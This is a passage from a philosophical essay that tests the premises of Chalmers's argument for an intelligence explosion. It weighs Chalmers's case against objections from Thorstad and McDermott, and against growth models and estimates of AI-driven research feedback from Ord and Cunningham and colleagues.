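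The other evidence is about timing. Suppose that intelligence required *n* steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth's whole habitable period. On planets where all the steps happened, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the time available, and the chance that the last one came within the first fraction *f* of that time is *f*ⁿ. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, which has roughly another billion years to run. With seven such steps, only about 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the successful planets would have finished as early as this one, and with twenty steps only about 1% would have, so there were probably few steps. The same model suggests that at most one of them happened in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

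These findings rule out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but they are consistent with a few extremely unlikely early steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", and that the argument should still raise one's confidence in human-level AI.

Chalmers was more cautious. He still thought the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but worries about complexity and selection effects made it doubtful enough that he gave it a secondary role and relied mainly on the emulation argument to support the premise. He needs only one sound argument. The emulation argument avoids the problem of luck because even if the brain arose through a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident, it now exists and people can study it.

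### Going beyond human level

This change has a cost at the next stage. The extension premise says that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and emulation is the route for which that is least obvious. Chalmers argues for the premise like this:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the capacity to extend the method.
3. Extending the method that produces AI will yield AI+.
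4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers says that lines 2 and 3 follow from this definition, which leaves line 1 as the only real question.

Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses, though genetic engineering might change that. Similarly, the better a brain emulation gets, the more closely it matches the original brain, and a perfect emulation of an average person has average intelligence. Running it a thousand times faster doesn't help by itself, since Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence. According to The New Atlantis, he said in a talk that neither method is extendible, but in the paper he says only that neither is obviously extendible.

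Machine learning is different because it doesn't try to copy anything. Developers give an initial system a learning algorithm and expose it to data or an environment it can learn from. If the result is as intelligent as a person, they can improve the algorithm or continue the training, and the method has no built-in stopping point at human level. Chalmers says much the same of artificial evolution and of direct programming, where people write the AI's program themselves.

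Chalmers has a fallback argument in case brain emulation comes first. Researchers could experiment on emulated brains and modify them, or set large numbers of them to work on AI at high speed, and so find an extendible method sooner. This prediction about research is plausible, but it is weaker than the claim that someone could simply improve a method that already works.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that "small finite extendibility is enough" for the extension premise. The method only has to extend far enough to get from AI to AI+, and he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods for going further.

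Chalmers defines AI by the average human and AI+ by the most intelligent one. A method that could improve on an average mind by only a few per cent would be extendible in the ordinary sense, but its results would still fall well short of AI+. Line 3 therefore follows only if the definition of an extendible method also requires that the improvements can cross the whole range of human ability. This is a small extra assumption, because that range is narrow compared with the distance from a mouse to a human.

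The human brain seems unlikely to be a natural limit on intelligence, since it has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts. Intelligence could still have a ceiling just above ours, or human designers might be able to create minds as good as their own but no better. Such views all depend on human level being special in some way, and Chalmers finds them implausible but doesn't rule them out.

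### The 2010 expectations, sixteen years later

In 2010, Chalmers said that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put its probability by 2100 at somewhat over one half. He evidently placed most of that probability after 2040. As of October 2026, neither date has arrived, so it is too early to judge either estimate.

Chalmers expected a long wait for human-level AI mainly because the right algorithms were lacking, and that reason looks much weaker now. He also had in mind the field's record of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Since then, one family of methods has kept improving for well over a decade and has produced systems that beat most people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and writing. Human-level AI before 2040 would be much less surprising today than it would have been when he wrote.

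Some people would say that human-level AI is already here, and whether they are right depends partly on the definition. Chalmers asks for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, on a single measure of behaviour that he never specifies. Current systems might already score above the average person on a measure that gives most weight to written intellectual work, but they might not on one that gives equal weight to learning a new job over several months or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Shulman and Bostrom's stricter standard requires a system to match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. A system could meet the first definition years before it met the second, so the equivalence premise isn't settled, even though the evidence for it is much stronger than in 2010.

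Shulman and Bostrom also expected this unevenness. They remark in a footnote that AI is unlikely to perform at a uniformly human level unless it closely emulates brains, because software was already superhuman in many fields. If so, a system whose weakest abilities have only just reached the human average will far exceed the best humans in others. On the strict standard, much of the step from AI to AI+ may therefore be complete by the time AI arrives.

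Of the four routes Chalmers listed, developers have mainly taken machine learning. They train large neural networks to predict text and other data, then train them further by rewarding good answers. Emulation has played no real part. This supports the extension premise, which would be in doubt if AI arrived by a method that people can't easily extend. That now looks unlikely. Developers have already extended machine learning many times, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms.

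All of that experience comes from systems whose human-level status is disputed, so it doesn't prove that improvement will continue past the best humans in every respect. A network that learns by predicting human writing might level off near the ability of the writers. This is less likely where developers can check answers automatically, as in mathematics and programming, because they can then reward solutions that no human has found. It is harder to see how a system would surpass the people it learns from where only human opinion can test an answer, as in much of philosophy and politics.

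The dispute over human-level AI may also matter less than it seems to. Chalmers notes that the path to superintelligence could start with a system well below human level overall, if that system could design a better one that could do the same in turn. In 2010 he thought it unclear whether any such system was possible. AI systems already speed up AI research, which makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

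## Testing the third premise: whether each generation can build a better one

The amplification premise takes the argument from AI+ to AI++, a much larger gap than the one between AI and AI+. Chalmers argues that a long series of systems will cross this gap, because each can build the next.

### From one step to many

Chalmers sets up the series with a few definitions. AI₁ is the first AI+, and AI₀ is its creator, human or artificial. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. After that, an AIₙ₊₁ is any system that an AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than its creator. The argument has three lines:

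1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.

Line 1 is true by definition, and so are two of the three claims behind line 2. The remaining claim is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could create.

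AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, so AI₁ can create something at least δ more intelligent than anything AI₀ can create. AI₀ can create AI₁, so AI₁ can create something at least δ more intelligent than itself. Absent defeaters, it will create such a system, AI₂. Applying the same reasoning to AI₁ and AI₂ gives AI₃, and so on.

Someone could challenge line 3, which looks like simple addition, by denying that any number of steps of size δ adds up to AI++. Chalmers responds by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th generation.

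A figure like "100 times human intelligence" means little without a specified measure. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough for the chosen multiple to count as superintelligence.

The size of δ also matters to the claim that AI++ will come "soon after". The first AI+ might be only slightly more intelligent than its creator. If each generation gained just 0.1%, a hundredfold increase would take about 4,600 generations. To fit them into thirty years, each system would have to build its successor in less than two and a half days. With gains of 10%, each would have about seven months. Chalmers relies on fast hardware for this part of the argument.

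### How much proportionality the argument needs

Line 2 depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For example, if one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the other's best.

The word "always" claims more than the argument needs, and Chalmers allows three restrictions:

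- The thesis can apply to a single class of systems, provided that people can build the first AI+ in the class and each member can build a successor that also belongs to it. It might fail for brains with implants, for example, and still hold for systems that come from machine learning.
- It can apply to one value of δ instead of every possible increase.
- It can apply to a limited number of generations, say fewer than 100, if that many are enough for superintelligence. A hundredfold increase in 100 generations requires gains of about 4.7% each time.

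With these restrictions, a critic has to argue that gains will shrink too much before the series reaches AI++, whichever class of systems people choose. It isn't enough to find an odd kind of system that designs badly, or to note that physics must stop the process eventually.

Chalmers's own example of failure is a series in which a 10% increase yields only 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. That series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. But gains can shrink in other ways, with very different results:

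| What happens to an initial gain of 10% | Where the series leads |
|---|---|
| It stays at 10% | 100 times the starting level after 49 generations |
| It shrinks with the square root of the level reached, to 5% at 4 times the starting level and 1% at 100 times | 100 times after about 180 generations |
| The *n*th gain is 10% divided by *n*: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | No ceiling, but 100 times takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations |
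| Each gain is 90% of the one before | Levels off at about 2.7 times |
| Each gain is half of the one before | Levels off at about 1.2 times |

In the second row, the proportionality thesis is false, but the series still reaches superintelligence, though it takes nearly four times as many generations. So the amplification premise can be true even if Chalmers's argument for it fails. In the fourth row, each gain is nearly as large as the last, yet the series never triples the starting level. The speed at which returns diminish therefore matters more than whether they diminish.

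### Chalmers's replies to the structural obstacles

Chalmers discusses three structural obstacles. Human intelligence might already be close to an upper limit. Or much greater intelligence might be possible, but humans might not be at a "takeoff point", meaning they can't build anything more intelligent than themselves. Or humans might be able to start the series, but with diminishing returns from then on.

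He replies to the first that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the upper limit. He replies to the second that his arguments for AI and AI+ already give some reason to think people can take the first steps. Both replies are reasonable, but they only help to show that the series can start. If AI++ requires a hundredfold increase over human level, a ceiling at ten times human level would rule it out and still be consistent with both replies.

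Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of the three. His main reply is that a 10% gain in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he says the difference in design capacities between Alan Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human would have designed "nothing of importance".

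Thorstad finds two faults in this comparison. It relies on a single, very favourable moment, when the easy discoveries in computing had not yet been made. It also switches between intelligence and design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design capacity" doesn't help, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his achievement suggests that he was a far better designer than the average person rather than a slightly better one.

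Both criticisms seem right. The example shows that talent can make an enormous difference in a young field, but the premise is about whether the fiftieth generation of designers will gain as much as the first.

A different worry is that designers who improve a system by small steps will reach a local maximum, a design that no small change improves even though better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers thinks this is less likely because intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a design is stuck only if no small change in any of them would improve it. Designers can also go straight to a promising kind of design that is quite different from the current one, which he calls "hill-leaping". Aircraft engineers did something similar when they switched from propellers to jets. He allows that some kinds of design might remain out of reach, but expects small steps and leaps to lead far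 beyond ordinary human capacities.

Chalmers also argues that even if intelligence levels off, much faster hardware would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. He later imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and suggested that it would be at least as superior to humans as a human is to a dog. But he had stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence. Falling back on speed therefore means giving up the premise as he defined it and keeping only the practical point that such a machine would change the world.

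### McDermott's limit and the superteacher

Drew McDermott thought the argument for the third premise failed. In a sentence Chalmers quotes, he objected that a series of increases reaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require each system to be ahead of its creator by at least δ.

Chalmers is right about the definitions, but his answer doesn't remove the worry. In the series with halving gains, δ is 10% and the second machine is only 5% more intelligent than its creator, so it doesn't qualify as an AI₂. That makes line 2 false, though line 3 can still be true. McDermott's point about limits is therefore best read as an objection to line 2, and for it to succeed he needs a reason to expect the gains to shrink.

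McDermott's reason, as already mentioned, was that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that his case for the third premise does not rely on extendible methods, since he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new and better methods. That expectation is very close to the proportionality thesis itself. If systems found new methods more slowly than the old ones ran out, progress would still level off.

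Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. McDermott had said it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest possible level. Chalmers added that it would be surprising if that level were even close to the highest, given that evolution has tried so few of the many possible computations. He also called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

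One of the best challenges to the thesis came from outside the symposium, when a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley observed that what is true of designing machines might also be true of teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

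The parody is useful because it has the same form as Good's paragraph but a conclusion that hardly anyone would believe. Chalmers suggests two places where it may go wrong. First, it is far from clear that we could produce the first superteacher by extending the methods we use to train ordinary teachers. Second, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, especially as the pupils approach the limits of the human brain.

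He notes that a defender of Good can say that AI design differs from teaching in these respects. There are good reasons to think so, since AI designers can change both the program and the hardware, while teachers must work with the brains their pupils were born with. A new AI system can also start from a copy of the last one, whereas each pupil starts out knowing almost nothing. Some human knowledge does accumulate in books and teaching methods, though, and it has not produced an explosion in teaching ability. Building on earlier work helps, but it doesn't guarantee proportionate gains.

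### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad goes further than McDermott by offering evidence that gains will shrink. He first argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and so needs very good evidence. On his reading, it requires growth to accelerate for a sustained period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He notes that even exponential growth can be slow. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, compared with twenty years at one doubling every two years.

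Chalmers's premise requires only that AI++ arrive within decades of AI+, not that growth accelerate. If AI++ means a hundredfold increase, growth of about 17% a year would produce that in thirty years. That would still be remarkable, but some technologies have grown faster for longer. Thorstad himself reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, or about 41% a year for fifty years.

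Thorstad's most important evidence is about research. He compares it to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, since the easy discoveries are made first and the harder ones remain. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty new drugs approved in the US, and in the 2000s to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In semiconductors, the progress produced by a given amount of research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't change this, because the difficulty comes from the problems, not from who works on them.

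He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Physical constraints are another obstacle. Chip makers already build transistors about ten atoms across, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. If the two grew in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear improvements in performance.

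This last argument depends heavily on the choice of measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess Elo ratings are logarithmic. When a player's rating grows linearly, the underlying strength that determines the odds of winning grows exponentially. In the standard system, every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. The same progress in computer chess can therefore be described as linear or exponential, and neither description is obviously the right one. This undermines Thorstad's use of the chess figures, but it creates just as much difficulty for anyone who says that a 10% increase in intelligence leads to another 10%, since they also have to specify how they are measuring intelligence.

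Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the abstract of his earlier working paper, but "undersupported" in the later version. His evidence fits the second description better. The record of drugs, crops and chips gives good reason to expect falling returns, and Chalmers offered little evidence to the contrary. But that record doesn't show that returns to AI research will fall fast enough to stop the series before AI++.

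### When machines join the research workforce

Falling returns to research may not stop growth. Each unit of semiconductor research achieved much less in 2014 than in 1971, but chips kept improving because companies kept spending more on research. In an intelligence explosion, the AI systems themselves would supply the extra research, so continued growth would depend on whether the supply of research grew faster than the problems got harder.

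Ord explains how economists model this, starting from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β is greater than 0 and represents Thorstad's fishing problem, in which later ideas are harder to find. If *L* stays constant, growth slows as *A* rises.

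Now let *A* be the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, and suppose that they do the research as well as people can. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power *C* multiplied by *A*, because doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting *CA* for *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *C*^λ · *A*^(1+λ−β)

If *C* stays fixed, growth is exponential when λ equals β and faster than exponential when λ is larger than β. When λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls over time. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero in many fields, but the outcome in this model depends on how β compares with λ.

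Ord cautions that a model like this describes an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers multiplies, not an explosion in intelligence. A million copies of an average scientist would not be an AI+ by Chalmers's definition, although they might well discover how to build one. They might also be less useful than a million different scientists, since they would share the same blind spots. But the model leaves out the possibility that the systems also make themselves more intelligent, so Ord regards it as something of a lower bound.

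### Estimating the strength of the feedback loop

Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems helping to build better AI systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how strong this process is. They express "proportionate" as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Their elasticity measures how the rate of algorithmic improvement responds to the level algorithms have already reached, with people, chips and other outside inputs held constant. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises by itself, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

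Chalmers compares the best systems that two designers could build, while the economists ask how quickly a designer improves on what already exists. They describe growth with an elasticity below 1 as "fizzling out", but efficiency can still rise a great deal. Suppose it initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. With an elasticity of 1, it rises a hundredfold in about four years. With an elasticity of ½, the square-root row in the table above, the same increase takes about sixteen years. So even a loop that fizzles out could satisfy Chalmers's premise, if a hundredfold gain in efficiency were enough for AI++.

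In the model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems discover better algorithms faster. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that each has roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.
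- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. This figure comes from studies of how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, rise with computing power.
- The response of research effort to capability is the least certain of the three. For the product to exceed 1, a one-point rise on the index has to increase research productivity by at least 15%.

They roughly estimate the last figure at 9%, which puts the product at about 0.6. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration unless outside inputs keep growing, but that it has been getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon.

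The result is sensitive to its inputs. Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary a lot, and one is a tenfold improvement a year rather than the threefold used in the calculation. Using the tenfold figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But research effort may also have grown faster than the authors assume, which would mean a lower return to research and so a higher threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

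Measuring intelligence is less of a problem here than it is for Chalmers. Cunningham and colleagues note that their choice of capability scale affects two of the three numbers but not the product. Capability appears only in the middle of the loop, and efficiency is fairly concrete, since it measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given performance. But nobody knows what level of efficiency would amount to AI++.

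### Measurements and company reports

The third number matters most to the conclusion but has the weakest evidence, resting largely on what people say about their own productivity. Outside researchers have estimated the first two from data on computing power, staff numbers and benchmark scores, although companies have published little about how they trained their models since 2024.

In a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, respondents said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, report that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, find the size of the gains hard to interpret but the upward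 trend clear.

None of the three figures measures research progress directly. People can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and AI systems may write longer programs than people would for the same job. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its models looking useful, though that doesn't make its figures wrong. A better test would be a randomised trial that measured how much more research people complete with a more capable system. Cunningham and colleagues list such a trial among the evidence they want.

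Tests of what AI systems can do without human help give mixed results. According to the companies' own reports, recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they solve few of the harder debugging problems. Outside the companies, Si and colleagues found that judges rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both how the systems chose what to study and how they carried out the research. This unevenness makes bottlenecks more likely, because any part of the research that AI can't do will limit the rest.

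### Bottlenecks in computing power

Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training a model involves two processes and AI helps to improve only the second. They use the formula 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂, where *A* is the overall efficiency and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If the two start out equal, even an infinite improvement in *A*₂ only doubles *A*. The same reasoning applies in Thorstad's example of the algorithm that can become only ten times faster. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, which the economists call a growth spurt.

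Computing power is the most discussed bottleneck of this kind. AI researchers have to test most of their ideas by training models, and by one estimate OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and the rest for the final training of models. If progress depends on experiments and the number of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. But they could also choose better experiments or learn more from small ones.

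How far labour can replace computing power therefore matters, and no one has a good answer. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive. Revenue from more capable AI may also pay for more chips, which would weaken the bottleneck, though chip factories and power stations take time to build. A shortage of computing power, like other resource shortages, could count either as a defeater or as a reason the premise is false.

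Even a reliable measurement of today's loop wouldn't show whether the third premise is true. Ord shows that whether growth goes to infinity in a finite time depends on returns over the whole process, so measuring part of it can't prove or rule out that outcome. Strong returns later can make up for weak ones earlier. He still regards an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. Chalmers doesn't need infinite growth, so for him the relevant range ends at AI++, but that range is still far larger than the part anyone has observed.

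### How long each generation takes

The economists' equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Ord argues that the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, is therefore crucial. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period, and intelligence can't become infinite by a given date however large the gains are. It can do so only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough, as they do in the speed explosion.

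Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink that far. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the instructions and tools around it, take only seconds, but they change only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. AI could shorten these times, but probably not without limit.

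Chalmers finds it plausible that progress would be exponential at first, at a speed that human researchers set, and then accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress would become exponential again, but much faster than before, and eventually level off. It could level off below the highest intelligence that physics allows because of the type of chip, the type of algorithm, a lack of training data on some subjects, or a limitation in the system that started the process.

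This course of events is consistent with Chalmers's premise, provided the ceiling lies above AI++. Short generations help him meet the "soon after" clause, but their length doesn't have to approach zero. At a 10% gain per generation, 49 generations of seven months each would take just under thirty years, while 49 generations of two years each would take 98, which is too long to count as "soon after".

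Defenders of an intelligence explosion can use the same distinction to answer Thorstad. In a strong version of the hypothesis, growth keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude. In a weak version, AI brings a period of unusually rapid progress once it contributes to research. Thorstad's evidence counts mainly against the strong version. The weak version is easier to support and may be almost as worrying. If AI merely made research ten times faster, to take Ord's example, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, with correspondingly less time to notice and correct mistakes, even though the curve of progress would have the same shape as before.

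The amplification premise doesn't require endless acceleration, but a burst of rapid progress is not enough unless it reaches AI++. A tenfold speed-up in research would help if human researchers could eventually have reached AI++ by themselves, since a century of their work would then take ten years. If their progress would have levelled off first, faster research would only reach the same ceiling sooner.

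## Testing whether other abilities grow with the ability to design AI

A machine could become far better than people at designing AI systems and remain mediocre at everything else. The three-premise argument makes this possibility easy to miss because it uses "intelligence" both for the ability that lets each machine build a better one and for the abilities that would make such machines matter to people. Chalmers separates these abilities in a second version of the argument, which doesn't mention intelligence.

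### Why Chalmers drops the word "intelligence"

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists explain this by a single underlying factor, general intelligence, or *g*. Chalmers notes that this idea is widely accepted but that some researchers reject it, including Cosma Shalizi, who argued in 2007 that *g* is a statistical artefact. Thorstad lists two commentators on Chalmers's paper, Chris Nunn and Jesse Prinz, as doubting that the concept of general intelligence makes sense.

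Even if *g* is real in humans, it may not carry over to machines. Abilities may be correlated in people because people have similar brains and upbringings, and AI systems need not have either. In a conversation published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019), Chalmers pointed out that the AlphaZero programs, which taught themselves to play the board game Go better than any human, outdo people only in that "one very limited dimension". A person who learned Go that well would almost certainly be good at other things too.

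Chalmers therefore replaces intelligence with cognitive capacities, specific abilities that one can compare between systems. He uses G for a capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with more still, and H for a capacity that we care about and that may grow along with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning ability. In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H.

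Marcus Hutter, one of the symposium's supporters of an intelligence explosion, wrote in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. Hutter summarizes Chalmers as starting from the claim that something like intelligence exists and that many capacities correlate with it. But the restated argument doesn't depend on either claim, since G and H only have to correlate with each other. The argument has no definite subject until someone specifies G and H, and each choice produces a different argument with its own premises to defend.

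### Strict and loose tracking

Chalmers states the relation between G and H precisely. He calls any function that assigns a positive number to each cognitive system a parameter. A parameter measures a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of that capacity. He then defines two ways in which a parameter G can track a parameter H within some class of systems, which he calls φ:

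- **Strict tracking.** A system with more G always has at least proportionately more H. In symbols, whenever *a* and *b* are in φ and G(*a*) > G(*b*), then H(*a*)/H(*b*) ≥ G(*a*)/G(*b*).
- **Loose tracking.** H passes any level one cares to name once G is high enough. In symbols, for every number *y* there is a number *x* such that every system *a* in φ with G(*a*) > *x* has H(*a*) > *y*.

If G strictly tracks H, a system with 10% more G has at least 10% more H. If G tracks H only loosely, a 10% increase in H might require twice as much G, or a thousand times as much. Chalmers adds that the condition for loose tracking must hold "nonvacuously", because otherwise G would loosely track everything if no system could ever have G above *x*.

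Chalmers describes loose tracking in words as a large enough increase in G always producing some small increase in H. His formula requires more, because it also rules out increases that shrink so quickly that their total stays below a limit. If H rises by 1, then by ½, then by ¼, and so on, it always rises again, but its total rise never exceeds 2.

Loose tracking also avoids part of the measurement problem that affects the amplification premise. Proportionate increases in H may no longer look proportionate if researchers switch to a logarithmic scale, but H will still eventually pass every level.

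### The argument in two premises

One more definition is necessary. For any parameter G, Chalmers writes G′(*x*) for the highest value of G that the system *x* can give to something it creates. G is self-amplifying relative to *x* if two conditions hold. First, G′(*x*) is greater than G(*x*), so *x* can create something with more G than it has itself. Second, G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from *x*, meaning its creations, their creations and so on, as long as G rises each time. The argument is then short:

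1. G is self-amplifying relative to us.
2. G loosely tracks H in systems downstream from us.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose levels of G and H far exceed human levels.

G grows by the same reasoning as in the amplification argument. If humans have a G of 100 and can build a system with a G of 110, strict tracking means that this system can build one with a G of at least 121, and so on. In general, if the first step multiplies G by δ, then

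G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ · G(AI₀)

where AI₀ is us. H doesn't appear anywhere in this reasoning. Premise 1 yields unlimited growth in G and would do so even if H stayed the same or fell. Only premise 2 connects that growth to anything else.

Premise 1 is the proportionality thesis with G in place of intelligence, so the restatement doesn't answer the objection from diminishing returns. Thorstad accepts in a footnote that the argument may work without the concept of general intelligence. His evidence that research gets harder as it goes on applies equally to a series of systems that differ only in their ability to design AI.

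In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh made the related objection that believers in an intelligence explosion confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. A program may use machine learning to get better at understanding texts or proving mathematical identities without getting better at designing learning algorithms. Walsh noted that the improvements to deep learning had come from considerable effort by human researchers.

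In Chalmers's terms, Walsh describes systems whose H rises while their G does not. This is a good reason not to treat progress on ordinary tasks as evidence for premise 1, but it doesn't count against premise 2, which requires H to follow G and not the other way round. The sentence Walsh quotes from Chalmers is also about people improving the learning algorithm after building an AI, so it belongs to the extension premise, which doesn't require the machine to improve anything.

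### How far H can lag behind G

Premise 2 requires only loose tracking, so H may grow much more slowly than G. Chalmers considers a case in which a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. The number of generations needed is then log_δ 1000 instead of log_δ 100. With gains of 10% per generation, that is 73 generations instead of 49, rounded up. At seven months each, the extra 24 generations take another fourteen years.

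Other relations between G and H give very different results. In the table, G and H both start at 1, and G grows by 10% per generation:

| How H depends on G | H when G reaches 100 | Generations until H reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| H = G | 100 | 49 |
| H = G^(2/3), which fits Chalmers's example | about 22 | 73 |
| H = √G | 10 | 97 |
| H rises by 1 each time G doubles | about 7.6 | 720 |
| H = 10G/(G + 9), which never reaches 10 | about 9.2 | Never |

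In the last row, H barely rises after G reaches 100. The machines keep building better designers and G explodes as before, but H stays just below ten times its starting level. Chalmers calls this kind of problem a correlation obstacle, meaning a reason why the capacities we care about might not grow along with a self-amplifying capacity. Some abilities clearly have a ceiling. Someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't get better at it, however good a programmer they become.

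The last two rows are hard to tell apart early on. When G reaches 100, H is higher in the row with the ceiling, although only the other row satisfies premise 2. So even if an ability has improved as AI systems got better at design, that doesn't show it will keep improving.

The row with 720 generations satisfies premise 2, but only after G has increased by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁹, and physical limits might well stop G long before that. Chalmers says that G needs to amplify itself only for as many generations as H takes to reach the desired level. Premise 1 is therefore harder to defend the more weakly H correlates with G, because it has to hold for more generations.

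### A separate case for each ability

Chalmers's examples of capacities that people care about are doing science, doing philosophy, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Many or most of these don't amplify themselves. A happier system, for instance, isn't thereby better at making still happier ones. Capacities like this can explode only if they correlate with one that does amplify itself, and evidence about one capacity may be of little use in judging another. Chalmers suggests only that such a correlation is more plausible for science than for happiness.

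Science is the most promising candidate because designing AI already involves much of what scientists do, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting experiments. But sciences differ in how much they depend on thinking. A better mathematician may need only time to produce better mathematics, while a better medical researcher still has to wait to see whether patients live longer. Weapons similarly have to be designed, which is engineering, and then manufactured, which takes materials and equipment.

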